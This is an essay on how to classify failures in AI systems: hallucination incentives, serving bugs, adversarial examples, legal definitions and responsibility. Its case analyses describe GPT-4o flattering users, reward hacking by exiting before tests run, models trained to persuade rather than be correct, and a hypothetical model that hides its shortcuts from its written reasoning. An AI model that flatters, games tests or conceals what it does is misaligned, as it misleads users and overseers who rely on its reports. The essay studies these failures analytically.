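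Suppose a company accidentally scrambles an attention head in the file it is about to release. Every user gets the same bad head, and no normal copy is in circulation for comparison. Floridi and colleagues would blame the company and deny that any copy dysfunctions. A selected-effect theorist would also blame the company, but would say that the head malfunctions in every copy, because it descends from a head that worked during training. The selected-effect view seems right, since the company could repair the model by going back to the file from before the accident.

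De Haas and Houkes (2025) reply directly to Floridi and colleagues in *Can't Software Malfunction?*. They say that the argument treats software as a self-contained unit that gives an engineer complete control over a machine. In practice, software is too complex for any technique to find every fault in it, and many people and programs help to create and run it. Its performance can therefore vary in unwanted ways without either a hardware failure or a design error. The point about control applies even more strongly to neural networks, because no engineer wrote their weights.

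### When the more truthful model scores worse

Suppose that the sentences in the training text that name Australia's capital say "Canberra" 70% of the time and "Sydney" 30% of the time. If a model gives "Canberra" the probability q and "Sydney" the rest, its average loss on that word is

L(q) = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

A model that matches the text, with q = 0.7, has a loss of 0.61, and a model that gives each city 50% has a loss of 0.69. A model that gives "Canberra" 99% is the most truthful of the three but the worst at prediction, with a loss of 1.39. Nearly all of that loss comes from the sentences that say "Sydney", because the model gave that word a probability of only 1%.

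Gradient descent would therefore make the truthful model less truthful. At q = 0.99 the slope of the loss is about 29, so the updates lower q until it reaches 0.7, where the slope is zero. If the model then picks words according to their probabilities, it outputs "Sydney" three times in ten, which is exactly the right rate by the standard of pre-training.

A developer could also set the model to always give its most probable answer, and the same weights would then produce "Canberra" every time. A real model's probabilities also depend on the preceding text, so "Canberra" might be much more probable in something that reads like an encyclopedia than in a casual conversation.

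Training on ratings sets a different standard. Suppose raters reward only "Canberra", and the developers apply the usual penalty for moving away from earlier behavior, with a strength (β) of 0.5. A model that initially answered "Canberra" 70% of the time would end up doing so about 95% of the time. If Williams is right that such training can give a model the function of naming the true capital, about one answer in twenty still fails by the model's own standard. These are ordinary errors, because nothing in the model has broken.

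### When guessing pays

The Sydney example depends on false statements in the training text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* shows how errors arise without them. "Hallucination" is the common name for a plausible falsehood from a language model. The proof compares producing true statements with the easier task of recognizing them. One can turn any language model into a judge of statements by counting a statement as valid when the model gives it more than a certain probability. The model's error rate then satisfies

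err ≥ 2 × err_judge − |V|/|E| − δ

err_judge is how often the judge is wrong when half of the statements are valid and half are false, |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements the model might produce, and δ measures how badly the model's probabilities match the text. For birthdays, each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is only 1/364. If the judge is wrong about 10% of the statements and δ is close to zero, the model will produce false birthdays at least about 20% of the time.

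Pre-training keeps δ small, because correcting a mismatch would be an easy way to lower the loss. So the errors come from doing well by the standard of pre-training. The problem is worst for facts with no pattern behind them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, we should expect a model with only pre-training to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but the usual grading discourages it. A correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns 0. A model with a 30% chance of being right therefore earns 0.3 points on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the other gave only partial credit.

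The proposed remedy is to tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and to subtract t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. If t is 0.5, a mistake loses 1 point. The guess with a 30% chance of being right then earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points on average, so the model scores better by abstaining.

If right-or-wrong grades shape a model, they select for guessing. Even if seven in ten guesses are wrong, the habit persists because of the three that are right, much as sperm exist because of the few that fertilized eggs. A wrong guess is therefore a failure produced by a habit that is working properly. Public tests select for guessing only if developers reward the same thing in training or use test scores to choose which version of a model to release.

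Whether hallucination is a misfunction in Floridi and colleagues' sense depends on whether it is avoidable. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* calls it inevitable only for models with no training beyond pre-training, since anyone could build a system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database and otherwise says "I don't know". But such a system is much less useful than a chatbot, so it is not the comparable alternative that Floridi and colleagues require.

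Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) go further in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, calling hallucination a defining limit of the usual language-model architecture. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a theorem that any computable language model will hallucinate. But the proof constructs a set of correct answers specifically to contradict the model, so it does not show that a model must be wrong about Australia.

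The evidence suggests that developers can avoid many errors of this kind, but not yet all of them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, say that hallucinations have generally become less likely, but that even leading models still gave confident wrong answers at significant rates. As with polluting cars, an error rate once accepted as unavoidable may count against a chatbot when its competitors do better.

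### Does a chatbot fail when it says something false?

Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, reject the word "hallucination" because it suggests that a chatbot normally represents the world and sometimes fails to. They prefer "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without concern for its truth. Their Scientific American article, *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, contrasts ChatGPT with Macbeth, whose usually reliable eyesight goes wrong when he sees a dagger that isn't there. They say ChatGPT never tries to represent the world, so its falsehoods are not failures to do so. It is bullshitting, on their view, even when its answer is true.

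They recognize that truth can help a chatbot to be convincing. In a passage that Willison (2024) quotes, they accept that true sentences may be more likely than false ones, which could make a chatbot more accurate than chance, but they deny that this gives it any intention to convey truths. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) similarly calls hallucinations a natural byproduct of how language models work, because the models operate within language, which the real world doesn't necessarily constrain.

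For a model with only pre-training, this account is close to Williams's view that the model's function is to predict probable text. It is less convincing for a chatbot whose later training rewarded correct answers. Automatic checks test whether some of those answers are true, and raters sometimes do too, contrary to Hicks and colleagues' claim that nothing in the process checks whether the text is true.

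Hicks and colleagues also infer what counts as a chatbot's failure from what it cares about, but a heart can fail without caring about anything. Even if no chatbot has ever cared about truth, training or its makers could have given it the function of producing true answers. The word "designed" is also ambiguous in their claim that language models are not designed to represent the world accurately. The claim may be true of the pre-training objective, but developers publish documents saying that they want honest and accurate models.

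In *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, Pantsar and Fabry (2024) reject the term "bullshit" along with "hallucination" and "confabulation", arguing that chatbots do none of these things, even metaphorically. If they are right, we can still ask which of the five kinds of failure a false answer belongs to, since none of those kinds requires a chatbot to have a mind.

### Three standards applied to real cases

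In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that the answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traced the complaints to three bugs in the systems that run the models. One bug sent some short requests to servers configured for very long ones. It affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, and 16% in the worst hour, after a routine load-balancing change. Another occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in an English answer.

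The third bug was in a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a particular chip. Claude calculates a probability for each possible next token, and other code then chooses among the most likely ones. Because of the bug, a shortcut for finding those tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results and could drop the most likely token. Suppose the network gave "Canberra" 95% and "Sydney" 5%, and the code dropped "Canberra". The user would see "Sydney", although the network had worked correctly.

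So the system malfunctioned, although the network did not. The engineers had built some of the surrounding software incorrectly, so this was faulty construction. Floridi and colleagues blame the compiler in a similar case, where it mistranslates a correct program. But the details also support de Haas and Houkes. The compiler bug in this system came and went depending on which operations had run before it and even on whether debugging tools were on, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

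In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and bad ideas. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this change, combined with others, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Some testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because its other tests and a trial with users looked good.

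If that explanation is right, the model did what its rewards had favored, so its flattery was not a malfunction, even though OpenAI had not intended it. The company's decision to release the update was a further act of selection, because it relied partly on how much users had liked the new version.

Reward hacking, such as making a program exit before its tests can run, belongs in the same category, because training rewards it. The malfunction is in the tests, which someone built to detect working code but which passed code that didn't work. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which human feedback made models better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly.

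A mistake in the training setup can have a similar result. Suppose engineers accidentally apply a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning, and the model keeps taking shortcuts but stops mentioning them. The penalty favored this silence, so judged by its training history, the model has not malfunctioned.

It is harder to say whether errors on adversarial examples are malfunctions. These are inputs that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network gets them wrong. A classifier might confidently call a picture of a panda a gibbon. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that the classifier is responding to patterns that do help predict the category. They altered each training picture slightly so that an existing network would put it in a randomly chosen category, then labeled it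 with that category. To a person, the pictures seemed to have the wrong labels. But a new network trained only on these pictures classified about 63% of ordinary test pictures correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing among the ten categories.

The tiny patterns thus carry information about what is in a picture, and training favored using them because they improved predictions. An attacker adds the pattern for a gibbon to a picture of a panda, much as someone might toss a pellet past a frog. The resulting error is a mismatch, because the classifier is sound but the pattern no longer appears with the animal it usually indicates.

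In *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020), Cameron Buckner suggested that some of these patterns could instead be artifacts of how networks process pictures. He compared them to lens flare in a photograph. The flare doesn't come from a defect in the lens, and someone who knows how to interpret it can use it to work out where the sun was.

Newer work complicates Ilyas and colleagues' explanation. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues found that the patterns were much less useful to networks trained by other methods, and suggested that they are shortcuts specific to one kind of training. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), Gorton and Lewis argue that the cause may be that a network represents more features than it has units. The features then have to share units,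 and small changes to an input can combine into a false signal. The weakness would be a by-product of an efficient arrangement that training favored. On all these explanations, a classifier can be working properly and still misclassify adversarial examples.

The table gives a verdict on each case by three standards. The first column of verdicts assumes that training can set a standard for parts of a network even if those parts had no rivals that lost. The last kind of evidence, what a part does now, is enough to describe the failure but not to determine whether anything is at fault.

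| Case | Training history | Intention | Present role | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hardware fault scrambles a useful attention head | The head malfunctions | The chatbot fails its makers | The head no longer contributes | Damage |
| A model with only pre-training says "Sydney" | Success | Failure, if the user wants facts | Its parts help to predict text | Unwanted success |
| A chatbot trained for accuracy sometimes says "Sydney" | Failure, but no malfunction | Failure | Its parts usually help to name capitals | Ordinary error |
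| Compiler bug in serving Claude | The network is sound | The system malfunctions | The code drops the network's best choice | Faulty construction |
| GPT-4o flatters users | Success | Failure | Flattery helps to win approval | Unwanted success |
| A model cheats on programming tests | Success | Failure | Cheating helps to pass tests | Unwanted success |
| A misplaced penalty leads a model to hide its shortcuts | Success | Failure, after a mistake in training | Silence helps to avoid a penalty | Unwanted success |
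| An altered picture fools a classifier | Failure, but no malfunction | Failure | Tiny patterns determine the answer | Mismatch, or a by-product of training |

In cases of damage and ordinary error, something went wrong whether we judge the model by its training history or by its designers' intentions. The two standards conflict whenever a model succeeds at what training selected for but its designers didn't want. Examining the network more closely can't settle these cases, because people who favor different standards can accept the same account of how the network works.

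### How laws and official reports use the word

The European Union's AI Act (2024) defines an AI system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, as specified in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. It defines performance as the system's ability to achieve that purpose. On these definitions, what a system is for doesn't depend on its training history or on purposes the provider never stated. The Act also counts a "malfunctioning" that leads to a death or certain other serious harms as a serious incident, but it doesn't define "malfunctioning".

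General-purpose models are hard to fit into this scheme because the Act defines them by their ability to perform a wide range of tasks, not by a purpose. Their providers must document the tasks they intend a model to perform, but when a model can do so many things, that list may not help much in deciding which errors are failures. Whoever builds a product with the model usually gives it a more specific purpose. A company can also change a system's intended purpose, much as the new owner of Dennett's coin detector in Panama gave it a new function by choosing it for a new job. If the change makes the system high-risk under the Act, the company takes on the provider's legal duties.

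The international reports on AI safety use "malfunction" far more broadly. Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Their chapter on malfunctions covers both unreliable systems and systems that operate outside anyone's control. They define reliability as the extent to which a system works as its developer *or* user intends. The chapter includes hallucinations, failures on unfamiliar inputs, and even the agent that ran past a coin because coins had always been at the end of the level. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), also listed harm from using a system for tasks it isn't suited to.

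All five kinds of failure are malfunctions in this sense. The reports need to separate harms that nobody intended from harms that criminals cause on purpose, and this is a reasonable way to do it. But the chapter's title doesn't imply that these systems are broken. Fresco and Primiero (2013) had already argued in *Miscomputation* that malfunction in the usual philosophical sense is only one type of computational error.

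The word "malfunction" will soon matter more in European courts. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that go on the market after December 9, 2026. If an injured person shows that an "obvious malfunction" in ordinary use caused the damage, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the company can try to rebut this. Otherwise the person has to prove the defect, normally by showing that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect. A company might avoid the presumption by arguing that its chatbot worked exactly as trained, but that would not show that the chatbot was safe enough.

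### Where to look for a repair

Developers who know what kind of failure has occurred know where to start looking for the cause. If the weights are damaged, replacing them with an intact copy will fix the problem. If the construction was faulty, developers have to correct the program that converted or runs the model. In a mismatch, they can retrain the model on newer data, connect it to a search engine or restrict what people use it for. They can reduce ordinary errors by training the model more or by allowing "I don't know" as an answer. An unwanted success will recur until they change what training rewards.

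Anthropic ended the worst of its problems by correcting or withdrawing code, and retraining Claude would have been wasted effort. OpenAI also withdrew an update, but to prevent more flattery it had to look at how it combined its rewards. Checking a model against its specification can miss flattery if the specification doesn't cover it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats three tasks as separate areas of research: defining a system's purpose, building the system, and checking that it works as specified. A failure can start in any of them.

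Ordinary errors can hide a malfunction. Suppose a chatbot gets 5% of questions wrong, and a bug then ruins the answers to 0.8% of requests, raising the error rate to about 5.8%. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone typically moves the result by about 0.7 percentage points, so one test would probably not reveal the bug. Anthropic had a similar problem in August 2025, when the first complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Its evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

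### Whom to hold responsible

Floridi and colleagues conclude that if what people call software malfunctions are really design errors, only the designer is responsible for them. A malfunction would then not excuse the maker of software as a sudden mechanical failure may excuse a driver. De Haas and Houkes think this view gives software engineers a wider responsibility than the makers of other artifacts, and that it assumes a control over machines that engineers do not really have. According to a summary of their paper on Understanding Software (2025), there is generally no single, clear answer to what failed, why it failed and who could have anticipated it.

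The compiler bug shows how responsibility for an error can be shared. A separate team developed the compiler, and Anthropic worked with them on a fix. But Anthropic had removed a workaround that had been hiding the bug, because its engineers believed they had solved the underlying problem. The company acknowledged that it had fallen short of its own standard and that its evaluations had gaps it should have found.

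An unwanted success shifts attention to the people who chose the data and the rewards. "The model did what we trained it to do" is a poor excuse from those who decided how to train it, especially if they could have foreseen the result. Hicks and colleagues have a related worry that talking about a chatbot as though it were an agent that hallucinates may lead people to blame the program instead of its programmers or users.

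Users can be responsible even if the chatbot did malfunction. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) mentions lawyers who were fined $5,000 for submitting legal research that cited invented cases they believed were real. The lawyers could have looked the cases up before submitting them, whether the chatbot had malfunctioned, erred by chance or done exactly what its training had favored.
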